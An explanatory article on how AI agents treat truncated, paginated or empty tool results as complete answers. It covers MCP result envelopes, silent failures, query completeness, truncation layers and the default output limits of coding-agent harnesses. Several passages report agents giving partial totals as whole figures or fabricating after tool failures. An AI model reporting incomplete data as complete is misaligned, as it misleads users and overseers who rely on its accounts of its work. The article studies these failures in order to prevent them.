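# How AI Agents Mistake Truncated, Paginated or Empty Tool Results for Complete Answers

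## Tool results and the ways they can be incomplete

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until it answers a question or finishes a task. The tools are ordinary programs, such as file readers, databases, search engines and the interfaces (APIs) that let software query a company's services. The agent depends on these programs for anything outside its training data, and they often return only part of what they hold. A file reader may stop partway through a long file. A database may return only the first fifty of several thousand records until the agent requests more, or return nothing because the query used a different word from the one in the records. The agent then sometimes reports a partial result as complete, or reports that something does not exist when the query missed it.

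### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how a typical agent, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, works. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model produces either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as running `ls` to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call.

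A short session in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows the same pattern. The user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file. The model first requests a test run, and the harness returns three failures. The model reads two files, edits one and runs the tests again. They pass, and the model writes that it has fixed the bug.

Nothing in this cycle checks whether a tool result is complete. The loop ends when the model stops requesting tool calls, so a model that mistakes a partial result for a full one stops early. Anthropic's harness still labels the session `success`, which means only that the model finished normally.

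The harness also has to fit everything into the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can read at once. Developers measure it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists one million tokens for the company's current models and 200,000 for its others. The model's output shares this space with the prompt, which includes tool definitions, earlier messages and every tool result, and one large file can take thousands of tokens. A model's accuracy also falls as the window fills, so a result that fits may still be worth shortening.

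Developers therefore limit tool output. *Tool Output Design*, a course by the software company Vercel, recommends capping each file read at 500 lines and each text search at 50 matches. Developers can also limit the whole session. Anthropic's harness lets them set a maximum number of tool-using turns or a maximum cost, though it applies neither by default. When the context window is nearly full, the harness replaces older messages with a summary, so a result that the model first received in full may later be reduced to a few sentences.

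### One result in four versions

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. A server publishes a list of its tools, the harness sends a request to call one, and the server returns the result as JSON, a text format.

Suppose that a user asks which invoices a customer, Harbour Foods, has not paid. The company's database holds five such invoices. The agent calls an invoice tool, and the server replies with a message in the format of Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification:

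```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "isError": false,
    "structuredContent": {
      "invoices": ["A-101", "A-102", "A-103", "A-104", "A-105"]
    }
  }
}
```

(A real message would also have a field named `content`, usually containing the same data as plain text.) The list of invoices is the payload, the data that the agent wanted. The fields around it form the envelope, which identifies the message and gives the status of the call. If the message travels over the web, it has another envelope with a numeric status code, which is 200 for success.

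Here is the `result` part again, first whole and then in three other forms that the same agent might receive:

```json
// Whole
{"resultType": "complete", "isError": false,
 "structuredContent": {
   "invoices": ["A-101", "A-102", "A-103", "A-104", "A-105"]}}

// Truncated
{"resultType": "complete", "isError": false,
 "structuredContent": {
   "invoices": ["A-101", "A-102", "A-103"]}}

// First page, with a cursor
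{"resultType": "complete", "isError": false,
 "structuredContent": {
   "invoices": ["A-101", "A-102"],
   "nextCursor": "eyJwYWdlIjogMn0="}}

// Empty
{"resultType": "complete", "isError": false,
 "structuredContent": {
   "invoices": []}}
```

An agent that only counted the entries would report five unpaid invoices from the first version, three from the second, two from the third and none from the fourth. In the second version, a program between the database and the model cut the list to a size limit without adding a notice. In the third, the server returns two invoices at a time with a cursor, a token that the caller sends back to get the next part. The fourth is empty even though the invoices are still in the database, perhaps because the agent asked for invoices with the status "unpaid" and this database files them under "open".

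All four have the same success status. The word "complete" is easy to misread because it describes the progress of the request, not how much of the database the payload covers. In Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), it means that the request completed successfully and that the result contains the final content. The other core value of the `resultType` field, `input_required`, means that the server needs more information before it can finish. An example in Model Context Protocol's *Pagination* (2026) has both `"resultType": "complete"` and a cursor for the next page in one result.

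MCP's pagination rules apply to the four operations that list a server's tools, prompts, resources and resource templates, but not to the data a tool returns. Whoever writes the invoice tool has to decide whether to provide a cursor, what to name it and where to put it, which is why the cursor in the third version is inside the payload.

In Bolin's example from Codex, the harness passes a tool's output to the model as an item with three fields: a type, an identifier for the call, and the output as a string of text. The item has no status field, so in a format like this, the model sees a warning that the data is partial only if the output text includes it.

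### Silent failure

Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, audited ToolUniverse, an environment that connects agents to scientific databases and other research tools, and confirmed 91 failures in the 15 tools they examined by hand. They define a silent failure by three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The tool call appears successful.
2. The returned information is insufficient for the intended task.
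3. Nothing adequately discloses the limitation to the agent or the user.

Their example is an API that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records to an agent, which then reports them as "the records".

The truncated invoice list meets all three conditions. The first page is harder to classify. Its cursor discloses that more invoices exist, but this helps only if the cursor reaches the model and the model recognizes what it means. A harness that passed on the invoice numbers but dropped the cursor would turn a disclosed limit into a silent one. The empty list is the full answer if Harbour Foods owes nothing and a silent failure if it has five open invoices, and the JSON is identical in both cases.

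*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found this last problem in live commercial APIs. It argues that an agent calling such an API cannot tell a query that matched no records from one that the server misinterpreted or partly discarded. Both return status code 200 and a well-formed response, and no field marks the difference.

The second condition in the audit's definition is wider than missing records. Singh and colleagues also count information that a tool has transformed or left ambiguous. One database in their audit, for example, files a chemically modified form of a protein under the name of the unmodified protein, so a search can return every record and still lose the distinction that a biologist needs. For incomplete results a narrower sense is enough: a call that looks successful but returns less than the task needs, without any sign of it. (Other researchers use the same term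 for quite different things. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) it refers to agent-written code that passes its tests but contains a security flaw, and in *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) to a correct answer that an agent reached by a defective process.)

An explicit error fails the first condition, because the call does not appear successful. MCP has two kinds of explicit error. If the server cannot process the request, perhaps because no tool of that name exists, it returns an error message instead of a result. If the tool runs into a problem, the server returns a result with `isError` set to true and an explanation, such as "Invalid departure date: must be in the future." The specification recommends that harnesses pass this second kind to the model, which can then correct its call and try again. Passing on the first kind is optional, and Model Context Protocol's *Errors*,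 a guide for developers, describes it as an error that the model never sees. If a harness caught such an error and gave the model an empty string, it would turn an explicit error into a silent failure.

Wrong and outdated values are a separate problem, though they can be just as hard to notice. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, built a benchmark with eight types of failed tool result. Two of them, a server error and a timeout, have the status "error" in the envelope. The other six have the status "ok", and among these the benchmark lists truncated and empty results separately from stale and corrupted ones. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. The entries in a truncated list may all be correct, and the remedy is to fetch the rest. Fetching more pages won't update an account balance from last month, because that record is already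 complete.

Some results are wrong because they contain too much. Li and colleagues searched a commercial directory for vice presidents at companies of a certain size and got 28,417 people. When they wrote the size range with a hyphen instead of the comma the vendor expects, they got 160,884, exactly as many as with no size filter. The server had ignored the filter and reported success. Li and colleagues consider this more dangerous than an empty result, which a careful reader would at least find suspicious. An agent that accepted these 160,884 people as the answer would make much the same mistake as one that trusted a truncated list, since in both cases it would be answering a different question from the one the user asked.

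### From a result to an answer

When an agent reports a tool result as the full answer, it relies on an inference that it rarely writes out. Call the result R:

1. The tool returned R for the query.
2. The query asked what the agent meant to ask.
3. The tool searched everything relevant.
4. The tool returned everything it found.

Therefore, R is the full answer.

The reasoning is sound if all four premises are true, but a successful call establishes only the first. If the fourth is false, the result sometimes contains evidence of it, such as a cursor or a total that exceeds the number of records. There is usually no such evidence when the second or third is false, since a result does not normally list the words the database would have accepted or the records that lay outside the search. The 160,884 records would have looked plausible on their own, so Li and colleagues had to run further searches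 and compare the counts to find the ignored size filter.

Each of the last three premises can fail in ordinary use:

- **Premise 2:** in Li and colleagues' directory search, the job title "vp" matched 28,417 people and "vice_president" matched none, because the vendor's vocabulary contains only the first.
- **Premise 3:** a search for a disease in CIViC, a database of cancer variants that Singh and colleagues audited, may miss evidence that curators filed under the disease's subtypes.
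- **Premise 4:** the search tool for EMDB, an archive of molecular structures with more than 61,000 entries, returns at most 1,000 rows.

The truncated invoice list and the first page both break premise 4, but the empty list does not, because the tool found no matches to leave out. If the empty list is misleading, the problem is the wording of the query (premise 2) or the reach of the search (premise 3), and requesting more pages will not reveal it.

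## When a partial result is enough to answer a question

A result can fail premise 4 and still give the right answer. If a user asks only whether Harbour Foods owes anything, a list cut from five unpaid invoices to three is enough, but calculating how much it owes requires all five.

A result is complete for a question if it gives the same answer as the whole source would. This condition can be written as Q(R) = Q(S), where R is the result, S is the source and Q is the question, treated as a function that turns a set of records into an answer. Database researchers use an equation of the same form. Razniewski (2014), in *Query-driven Data Completeness Management*, calls a query complete when the available database gives the same answer as an ideal database with nothing missing. A table with gaps can be complete for one query but not another. In a school example from *Verification of Query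 Completeness over Processes* (2013), the table of pupils is incomplete, but a query for the pupils of class 2 is complete because John is the only one and the table includes him.

### One page of invoices

Suppose that a company's database holds 1,240 invoices, of which 310 are unpaid. An agent calls a tool that returns only the newest 100, and 60 of these are unpaid. The 60 add up to $96,000, and the largest is for $7,400. All 310 add up to $520,000, and the largest is for $18,500. An agent that treated the page as the whole database would answer eight questions as follows:

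| Question | Answer from the page | True answer | What the page establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an unpaid invoice? | Yes | Yes | The answer |
| Are all invoices paid? | No | No | The answer |
| Is there no unpaid invoice above $10,000? | None | There is one for $18,500 | Nothing, and it misleads |
| How many are unpaid? | 60 | 310 | At least 60 |
| How much do customers owe in total? | $96,000 | $520,000 | At least $96,000 |
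| How large is the largest unpaid invoice? | $7,400 | $18,500 | At least $7,400 |
| What share is unpaid? | 60% | 25% | Almost nothing, and it misleads |
| Which invoices are unpaid? | 60 invoices | 310 invoices | 60 correct entries |

The page fully answers only the top two questions. For the count, the total and the largest invoice, it gives a lower bound, so the agent can say that "at least 60 invoices are unpaid" but not that "60 invoices are unpaid". The bound on the total assumes that no amount is negative, since an unseen credit note could lower the total. If the agent also knows that the database holds 1,240 invoices, it can calculate an upper bound on the count by assuming that all 1,140 unseen ones are unpaid. The count then lies between 60 and 1,200 and the share between 5% and 97%. These ranges are correct but too wide to be much use.

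Agents sometimes report a partial total without saying "at least". *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes an agent that received half the rows of a table and gave 32,000 as the revenue across all rows, when the true figure was 48,750.

A partial result can also give the right answer by luck. If the $18,500 invoice had been among the newest 100, the page would have been enough to identify the largest invoice, but the agent could not have known this from the page. The agent needs a guarantee that no possible set of unseen records would change the answer. *Obtaining Complete Answers from Incomplete Databases* (Levy, 1996) showed that deciding whether a query's answer is complete amounts to deciding whether inserting rows could change it. *Relative information completeness* (2009) defines a database as complete for a query if every possible addition of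 rows either violates a known constraint or leaves the answer unchanged.

The amount of data needed to guarantee a correct answer depends on the calculation. Razniewski proves that a count is correct only if the query retrieves every matching row. A sum is still correct if the only missing rows contribute zero, and a maximum is correct if the result includes a record at least as large as any that is missing.

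### Findings that more data cannot overturn

If an agent finds one unpaid invoice in a partial result, it can conclude that unpaid invoices exist and that not all invoices are paid, whatever the other 1,140 records contain. But it can't conclude that there are no unpaid invoices until it has seen every record, because a single unseen one could be unpaid.

The technical term for this difference is monotonicity. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) defines a program P as monotonic if P(S) ⊆ P(T) for any input sets S and T where S ⊆ T. More input can add to the output but never remove anything from it. The paper explains the idea with two tasks for a network in which each machine holds only part of the data.

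A deadlock occurs when database transactions wait for each other in a circle and none can proceed. A machine that finds such a circle in its own part of the data can report it immediately, because further data can only reveal more circles. Garbage consists of objects in memory that a running program can no longer reach. A machine looking for garbage has to wait for data from all the others, because a link stored on another machine may complete a chain of references to an object that looks unreachable.

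Under Hellerstein and Alvaro's general result, the CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity"), machines can reach a consistent output without coordinating if and only if the program is monotonic. *Relational transducers for declarative networking* (2010) contains an early proof of the theorem for database queries.

The machines in the network eventually receive every record, so a monotonic program ends with the full output, but an agent that stops after one page never receives the rest. "Which invoices are unpaid?" is a monotone query, so the 60 entries are guaranteed to be correct, but 250 are still missing. If the agent presents the 60 as the full list, it also claims that there are no others.

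A count is not monotone under the definition above, because the output {60} is not a subset of the output {310}. But if we order the outputs by numeric value, extra records can only raise the count, so 60 is a valid lower bound. (*Complete CALM* (2026), a generalization, has the user declare an order for inputs and outputs before applying the theorem.) A share can rise or fall as records arrive, so the 60% is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

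The most common value in a partial result is certain to be the most common overall if its lead over the runner-up exceeds the number of unseen items. *PEEK* (2026), a paper on agents that work through long texts, includes an example where this condition wasn't met. The agent had to find the most common label among 388 items, but it split them into ten chunks of 30 and so covered only 300. It named the wrong label, and the critique in the example attributes the error to the 88 skipped items.

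Missing input can also make a result too long. In relational algebra, the standard set of operations on database tables, this happens only with set difference, the one non-monotone operator. To answer "Which customers have never paid us?", an agent starts with all customers and removes those with a payment on record. If a tool truncates the list of payments, customers who have paid will appear in the answer, and the agent may send them reminders.

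Identifying an invoice as "unpaid" can involve the same operation, though the word doesn't make this obvious. If the database stores a status with each invoice, an unpaid invoice on the page is as reliable as any other record. But a tool might instead work out the status by looking for a matching payment. A truncated payment list would then make paid invoices look unpaid, so even the "yes" in the top row of the table would be unreliable.

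Researchers at Microsoft classified these errors. In *Partial results in database systems*, Lang, Nehme and colleagues argued that when a query continues after some of the data has become unavailable, it is sometimes better to return and explain a partial result than to avoid one. Lang, Nehme and Rae (2015), in *Database Optimization for the Cloud*, set out a version of the classification in which a result may have the right number of rows, lack some ("incomplete"), contain extra ones ("phantom"), or have either fault ("indeterminate"). They separately classify its values as credible or non-credible. A count of unpaid invoices made from one page has the right number of rows, which is one, but the count itself is non-credible.

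*Partial Result Classification*, a patent application from the same team (Lang, Nehme and colleagues, 2015), gives an example with most of these faults at once. A query computes an average for each group of records and keeps only the groups whose average passes a filter. Run on incomplete data, it returns three groups. One is correct, one has the wrong average, and one should not be there. Two groups that belong in the result are absent, perhaps because all of one group's records were missing and the other's miscalculated average failed the filter.

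Denials are easy to overlook when they are part of a request. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, use the instruction to cancel "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva", which assumes that there is no other reservation for her. A lookup that returns only the first match shows that a reservation exists, but not whether it is the only one. The agent could tell if the lookup also returned the total number of matches.

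To measure the harm, Zhao and colleagues added a second customer to a simulated retail help desk, with the same name and zip code as the person making the request. The lookup returned only the first match. When the wrong customer came first in the database, 13 models changed that customer's records or used that customer's payment method in about a quarter of conversations. Two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. When the right customer came first, the 13 models never made either mistake. The lookup left out one of the two matching customers in both conditions, so whether the agent's assumption did any damage depended only on the order of the records.

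### Why the order of the records matters

Sort order also explains why 60% of the invoices on the page are unpaid when the true share is 25%. The tool returned the newest invoices, which customers have had the least time to pay. Of the 1,140 older invoices, 250 (22%) are unpaid.

A random sample of 100 would have been far more informative. It would contain 25 unpaid invoices on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75 × 1,140/1,239), or about 4.2, so roughly 95% of such samples would contain between 17 and 33. A count of 60 is more than eight standard deviations above that average. The usual margin of error for a sample of 100 therefore does not apply to a page of 100. The next page would probably have a similar bias, because it would contain the next-newest invoices.

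Sorting by relevance has the same effect. If an agent searched customer complaints for "late delivery" and read the top 50, nearly all of them would concern late delivery, even if few complaints overall did. Some tools order results in ways unrelated to the question. *Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026) reports that the usual file-search commands list matches in the order they walk through the folders, alphabetically at each level, so a truncated list favors folders whose names begin with early letters.

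For a question that needs only one record, the order within the page may hardly matter. Petrova and colleagues gave five models lists of files and asked which file was most likely to contain the code relevant to a reported problem. The right file was always among the candidates, and the models could find it wherever it was in the list. Better sorting put it at the top in 70–72% of the tasks instead of 50%, but no model's accuracy changed by more than 2.8 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

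A sort by date does let the agent answer a narrower question completely. If the oldest invoice on the page is from 3 November, the page includes every invoice issued from 4 November onward, so the agent can work out what share of those is unpaid. (Others from 3 November may be on the next page.) *Complete Approximations of Incomplete Queries* (2024) studies this kind of substitution, which replaces a query that the data can't answer completely with a narrower or wider one that it can. An agent that reported the 60% with these dates would be right.

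### Sorted lists, gaps in the source and requests for examples

A partial result can also be enough for a query that is not monotone, such as a top-ten list. If a user asks for the ten largest unpaid invoices, the tool can select the unpaid ones, sort them by amount and return the first ten. The query is not monotone because a new record could displace one of those ten. Ten records out of 1,240 are still enough, because the sort order guarantees that no unpaid invoice the agent hasn't seen is larger than the tenth. *Weak Forms of Monotonicity and Coordination-Freeness* (2012) similarly shows that machines in a network can answer some non-monotone queries without coordinating if they can infer which facts do not exist.

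The agent does have to be right about how the tool sorted and filtered the results. If the tool took the ten largest invoices and then removed the paid ones, four might remain, and the list would omit every unpaid invoice outside the top ten. If the database stored amounts as text, 9800 would rank above 18500, because the character 9 comes after the character 1.

The source itself can also be incomplete. Suppose the agent fetches all 1,240 invoices, but a clerk forgot to enter one for $30,000. The result is complete by the definition used here, since it matches the source, but the agent will still be wrong about the company's largest unpaid invoice. Razniewski's ideal database would include the forgotten invoice, so the same result is incomplete by that standard. No tool call will recover a record that nobody entered. Treating the database as a full account of the world is called the closed-world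 assumption. Motro (1986) objected that this assumption is often unrealistic for a whole database, and proposed recording which parts it does hold for, so that users can tell which answers are complete.

Missing data does not always affect an answer, even a negative one. Razniewski gives the example of a query that finds students who took Greek by combining a table of students with a table of course results. If the results table is known to be complete and contains no Greek results, then nobody took Greek, no matter how many students are missing from the student table.

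Finally, a user may want only a few examples, such as any three unpaid invoices. Requiring the page to give the same answer as the whole source is then too strict, because the whole source might have yielded a different three. A more sensible test is whether the answer from the page would also be an acceptable answer from the whole source. Three examples from the page pass this test, but the page can't satisfy a request for 100 unpaid invoices because it has only 60. Requests for typical examples are harder, because the newest invoices may not be typical.

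Lang and colleagues' patent application makes a similar distinction: a partial result may be enough to find a thousand customers who meet some condition, but not to bill a customer or report to a financial regulator. Tolerance for missing rows still needs a limit. Lang, Nehme and Rae point out that a system told only that missing rows are acceptable could return an empty result every time, which would be fast and use few resources but be useless. They propose that users specify a penalty for each kind of defect, which the system weighs against the resources needed for a better answer.

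## Truncation between the source and the model

Suppose that an agent requests all 1,240 invoices in a company's database as a CSV file, a text table with one record per line and commas between the fields. The result passes through several programs on its way to the model, and any of them can shorten it:

| Layer | What it does in this example | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Data source (the database) | Finds every invoice | 1,240 invoices, 124,000 characters |
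| API | Returns at most 1,000 records per request | 1,000 invoices, 100,000 characters |
| Wrapper (the code that presents the API to the agent as a tool) | Drops several columns, including the currency | 1,000 invoices, 60,000 characters |
| Transport (the connection that carries the message) | Delivers the message whole | 1,000 invoices, 60,000 characters |
| Harness | Keeps the first 30,000 characters | 500 invoices, 30,000 characters |

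The model receives 500 of the 1,240 invoices and can't determine which amounts are in dollars and which in euros. If the harness adds a notice that it kept 30,000 of 60,000 characters, the model can estimate that there were about 1,000 invoices. A truncation notice covers only the cuts made by the layer that wrote it, so this one leaves out the other 240 invoices, which never reached the harness.

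The database and the transport passed everything on in this example, but they don't always. Administrators can limit how many rows a database returns or how long a query may run. *Silent Tool Truncation*, a post on a personal blog, describes a failure in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that cut 8,000-character MCP responses to snippets of about 700 characters. The post attributes this partly to an overflowing memory buffer between two processes. The full response was in a file on the user's disk, but it never reached the model.

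Developers can miss such cuts because their logs may differ from what the model read. *Codex CLI v0.152.0 Stable* (2026) says that developers using OpenAI's Codex can attach a script that processes each MCP result before the harness applies its size limit. A script that counted the file paths in a search result would include any that the harness then removed.

Besides summarizing older messages, some harnesses shorten individual results that the model has already read. In one run in *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), the harness replaced a 26,684-character result with a 512-character view but kept the full text in storage. Claude Code's tool for reading web pages usually gives the model only an answer to a question about the page. The model writes the question, and a separate model call reads the page and answers it. Anthropic warns that Claude's reply can therefore leave out anything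 on the page that Claude didn't ask about.

### Where the failures in ToolUniverse arose

Singh and colleagues tried to trace each failure in their audit of ToolUniverse to one of these layers. They randomly sampled 63 tools, each a database or similar resource with one or more wrappers. For each tool, a language model read the documentation, release notes and reported bugs, and proposed ways the website, API and wrapper might disagree. An agent then ran queries designed to expose each suspected problem, and a language model judged the outcome. If the first query exposed a failure, the agent ran four more, with different inputs where possible.

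Singh and colleagues confirmed 91 failures in 198 test cases on 15 of these tools, with two of the researchers repeating the calls to the APIs and the agent. They attributed 52 of the failures to the API, which lacked something the website offered, and 25 to the wrapper, which lacked something the API offered. Most of the others came from the underlying resource or the agent's interpretation, and three had no clear origin.

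The authors also sorted the failures by what they affected, and one failure could count in several categories. Completeness was the most common category, with 28 of the 134 entries, followed by ranking and relevance with 21. In a separate count by type of problem, missing data or fields was the most common, with 38. For example, the API of BV-BRC, a database of bacterial and viral genomes, returns measures of each genome's completeness and contamination, but the wrapper drops them. An agent could retrieve every genome it asked for and still not know which ones were good enough to use.

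The clearest case of truncation is EMDB, the archive of molecular structures with the 1,000-row limit. A search can return less than 2% of its entries, and the authors cite it as a case where capped results were presented as complete. They classify the cap as a wrapper failure but elsewhere call it "API capping", so it isn't always clear whether a failure belongs to the wrapper or the API. In CTIS, the European register of clinical trials, the agent misjudged whether it had all the results because the register delivered them in pages.

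These figures don't show how often tools fail. The 91 failures are 46% of the test cases, but a language model had proposed those cases as possible failures and may have missed others. The paper also describes the selection of the 15 tools inconsistently, as random in one passage and as based on documented candidate failures in another.

The same caution applies to the split of failures between layers, because a search for disagreements between a website, its API and its wrapper will mostly find failures in the API and the wrapper. Agents might account for a larger share of failures in longer tasks that combine several tools.

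### What each way of cutting loses

A program that has to shorten a result can keep the beginning (the head), the end (the tail) or both. Vercel's course recommends the tail for the output of shell commands, with a cap of 5,000 characters. ToolRegistry's *Result Size Management*, the documentation of a software library that connects models to tools, describes a default that keeps both ends and marks the gap. A program can also keep every record but drop some of the fields. What goes missing depends on the kind of file:

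| What the program keeps | Log | CSV file | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Loses the final error and any summary | Keeps the column names but loses later rows | Keeps the imports but loses later functions |
| Tail | Loses the first error, which may have caused the rest | Loses the column names and earlier rows | Loses the imports and earlier definitions |
| Both ends | Loses errors in the middle | Keeps the column names but loses the middle rows | Loses functions that the visible code may call |
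| Some fields | Loses, for example, the time of each event | Keeps every row but loses whole columns | Loses, for example, the comments |

A shortened CSV file is easy to mistake for a whole one because each remaining row still makes sense by itself. The cut can also change the last value. If a character limit falls inside an invoice amount, 18500 can become 185, which is still believable. Code is often easier to recognize as incomplete, since a function may stop halfway or a bracket may never close.

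Hoxha's *chore: limit tool output*, a change to the coding agent Crush, shortens long tool results. When a result exceeds 50,000 characters, the code keeps the beginning, then drops its incomplete last line unless that would discard more than half of the remaining text. The code also removes the middle of any result longer than 5,000 lines and of any single line longer than 3,000 characters.

Many programs send JSON as one long line, so the limit on line length can cut most of it. Under these rules, a JSON result of 40,000 characters reaches the model whole if each record is on its own line, but the model gets only about 3,000 characters if the same records are on a single line.

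A program can avoid losing anything permanently by saving the full result to a file and giving the model a preview. Gumloop's *Why Did My Sandbox Output Get Truncated?* explains how the company's agent platform does this. When a result from most tools exceeds 8,000 characters, the model receives roughly the first 2,000 and the last 1,000, the file's location, and a description of its format, such as "JSON array with 50 items". The agent can then write a short script to extract only what it needs, such as the overdue invoices. This works only if the agent opens the file during the same conversation, because the file doesn't carry over to the next one.

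### Notices in the text and fields in the data

ToolRegistry uses two kinds of notice. For plain text, it puts a line with the original and shortened sizes above the output. For JSON, it removes items in a way that keeps the format valid and records the loss in a field of its own. Applied to lists of invoices, the two would look roughly like this:

```text
[Truncated: 20000 chars -> 2000 chars]
invoice,customer,amount
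A-101,Harbour Foods,7400
...
```

```json
{"invoices": ["A-101", "A-102"],
 "_truncation": {"omitted_items": 1238, "omitted_chars": 10245}}
```

The field gives the number of missing records, so the model can work out that there are 1,240 invoices, whereas the text notice gives only a character count. A program can also check the field reliably, so a harness could use it to fetch the remaining records or to stop a script from adding up a partial list.

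A text notice can cause errors when another program processes the output. A script that counts the lines of the first example would count the notice as an invoice. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, found a related problem in a tool that turned text search results into a ranked summary. The agent sometimes passed search results straight to a command that counted lines. Because the summary did not put one match on each line, the command returned wrong counts without an error.

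Because ToolRegistry's shortened JSON is still valid, software that ignores the `_truncation` field will read it without an error and treat the two remaining invoices as the full list. JSON cut off at a character limit would normally cause an error because its closing brackets are missing. If the limit leaves no room for the `_truncation` field, ToolRegistry cuts the JSON as ordinary text.

The harness can also keep track of truncation. When Claude Code shows the model only the first part of a file, it adds a notice containing the words "PARTIAL view". It then requires another read before the model can overwrite the file, which protects the unseen part even if the model overlooks the notice.

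### The limits of current agent programs

Until November 2025, Codex cut tool output at 256 lines or 10 KiB, whichever came first. The programmer Mario Zechner, quoted in *codex truncated tool calls* (2025), complained that the model saw the first 128 lines and the last 128 "but nothing in the middle". The model would miss 2,744 lines of a 3,000-line log.

Codex now measures its limit in tokens. The code change *Move shell to use truncate_text (#6842)* removed the line limit and added a notice that gives the number of tokens cut. When the model writes code that calls several tools at once, it can choose the limit for their combined output. *Add model-controlled truncation for code mode results (#14258)* sets the default at 10,000 tokens, or about 40,000 characters at ToolRegistry's estimate of four characters per token. That is about four times the old limit.

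Codex users can also set a limit for all tool output, and OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* gives 12,000 tokens as an example. Since September 2026 they have been able to set a separate limit for each MCP tool, which is useful because a search through a large codebase may need far more room than a list of chat channels.

Claude Code limits each kind of output differently. By default, one file read returns at most 25,000 tokens. If a file is longer, the model gets the first page and instructions for reading on, but if it is larger than 256 KB, the model gets only an error. Since version 2.1.296, the model can also request a whole file in one call if it fits in the remaining context window. A search for file names returns at most 100 files, with a flag if there are more. On macOS and Linux, however, the model normally searches with shell commands, so the limits on shell output apply.

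Those limits depend on whether the command succeeded. Anthropic's *Tools reference* puts the limit for a successful command at roughly 30,000 characters. If the output is longer, the model receives a short preview from the start and the path of a file with the rest. For a failed command, the limit is roughly 10,000 characters, and the model receives the start and end of the output but no file path. An agent investigating a failed test run may therefore have to run the tests again to see the middle of the log.

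*feat: add tool response truncation*, a change to the software company GitLab's agent system, cuts any tool result above 100 KiB to 5 KiB, so a result slightly over the threshold loses about 95% of its text. The change also adds a notice that the output is incomplete and suggests other approaches. The developer recommends testing this by asking for a summary of a large CSV or text file and checking that the answer mentions the incomplete data.

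These are the main default limits, with the way each program reports a cut:

| Program and output | Limit | What the model receives above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, file read | 25,000 tokens | First page and "PARTIAL view" notice (above 256 KB, an error) |
| Claude Code, successful command | About 30,000 characters | Short preview and file path |
| Claude Code, failed command | About 10,000 characters | Both ends, no file path |
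| Codex, code that calls several tools | 10,000 tokens | Shortened text, original token count and number of tokens cut |
| Crush | 50,000 characters | Head and a notice without the amount cut |
| GitLab | 100 KiB | 5 KiB, a notice and suggested alternatives |
| Gumloop, most tools | 8,000 characters | Both ends, file path and format |
| ToolRegistry, plain text | 64,000 characters | Both ends and a notice with both sizes |

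All of these programs notify the model of the cut in some form, but the model may not act on the notice.

### Does shortening the output help?

Agents need some limits on the length of tool results. Singh and colleagues found single ToolUniverse responses nearly as large as the agent's context window. Long results are also common in everyday work. Petrova and colleagues examined logs from software that connects coding agents to services such as project trackers. In those logs, 37% of calls to a tool that lists large projects returned more than 8,000 tokens, as did 28% of calls to a tool that shows proposed code changes.

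Long inputs can make models considerably less accurate. According to *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026), showing models 100 items instead of 10 lowered their accuracy by 10 to 16 percentage points and increased token use tenfold. With 100 items, the search succeeded close to 100% of the time, so failure to retrieve the right material didn't cause the drop.

The effect on cost is less obvious. The harness sends the whole conversation to the model at every turn, so users pay for the same tool result many times. Providers charge much less for text that they have stored from an earlier call, however. At the prices in Weinberger and Hozez's experiments, the total cost of one token of tool output is

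cost = p × (1.25 + 0.1n)

where p is the normal price of an input token and n is the number of later calls that include it. Their sessions averaged about 4.5 turns, so a token from the first turn cost about 1.25 + 0.35 = 1.6 times the normal price. In a session with 50 later calls, it would cost 6.25 times the normal price.

Weinberger and Hozez tested several programs that shorten the text sent to Claude Code. Their main experiment had 2,908 runs on 103 coding tasks. The most aggressive program removed 38.4% of the tool-output tokens, but the cost rose by 6.8%. Tool output accounted for about 3.3% of the cost, so cutting it by 38.4% could save at most about 1.3%. Most of the cost came from the harness's instructions and tool definitions.

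Shortening tool output also sometimes made the agent search again or run more tests, and each extra turn resent the whole conversation to the model. Shortening might save more money in longer sessions, where tool output would probably make up more of the bill.

The evidence that shortening reduces the number of solved tasks is weaker. On 29 Go programming tasks, the model solved five when it received exact excerpts of the relevant code and two when it received a compressed version. Weinberger and Hozez report p = 0.25, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

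GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* describes similar problems with GitHub Copilot. The company tested RTK, a utility that shortens shell output, which Weinberger and Hozez also studied. With RTK, Copilot completed about as many benchmark tasks as without it, but used more tokens and took longer on average. When the missing text mattered, the model opened the original output or ran the command again.

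GitHub then built a more selective version. It leaves source code and the output of arbitrary scripts unchanged, regroups search results without dropping any, and shortens only repetitive text such as installation and test messages, saving the original. An early version also shortened the output of `git diff`, which lists changes to code, but GitHub removed this feature because agents kept reopening the full output. With the final version, agents hardly ever opened the saved originals, and in a trial with users it saved 5.5% with no material loss of quality.

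Another saving required no loss of content. Copilot had been numbering every line of every file it read, although its editing tools no longer used the numbers. Removing them cut the average daily cost per user by about 3%.

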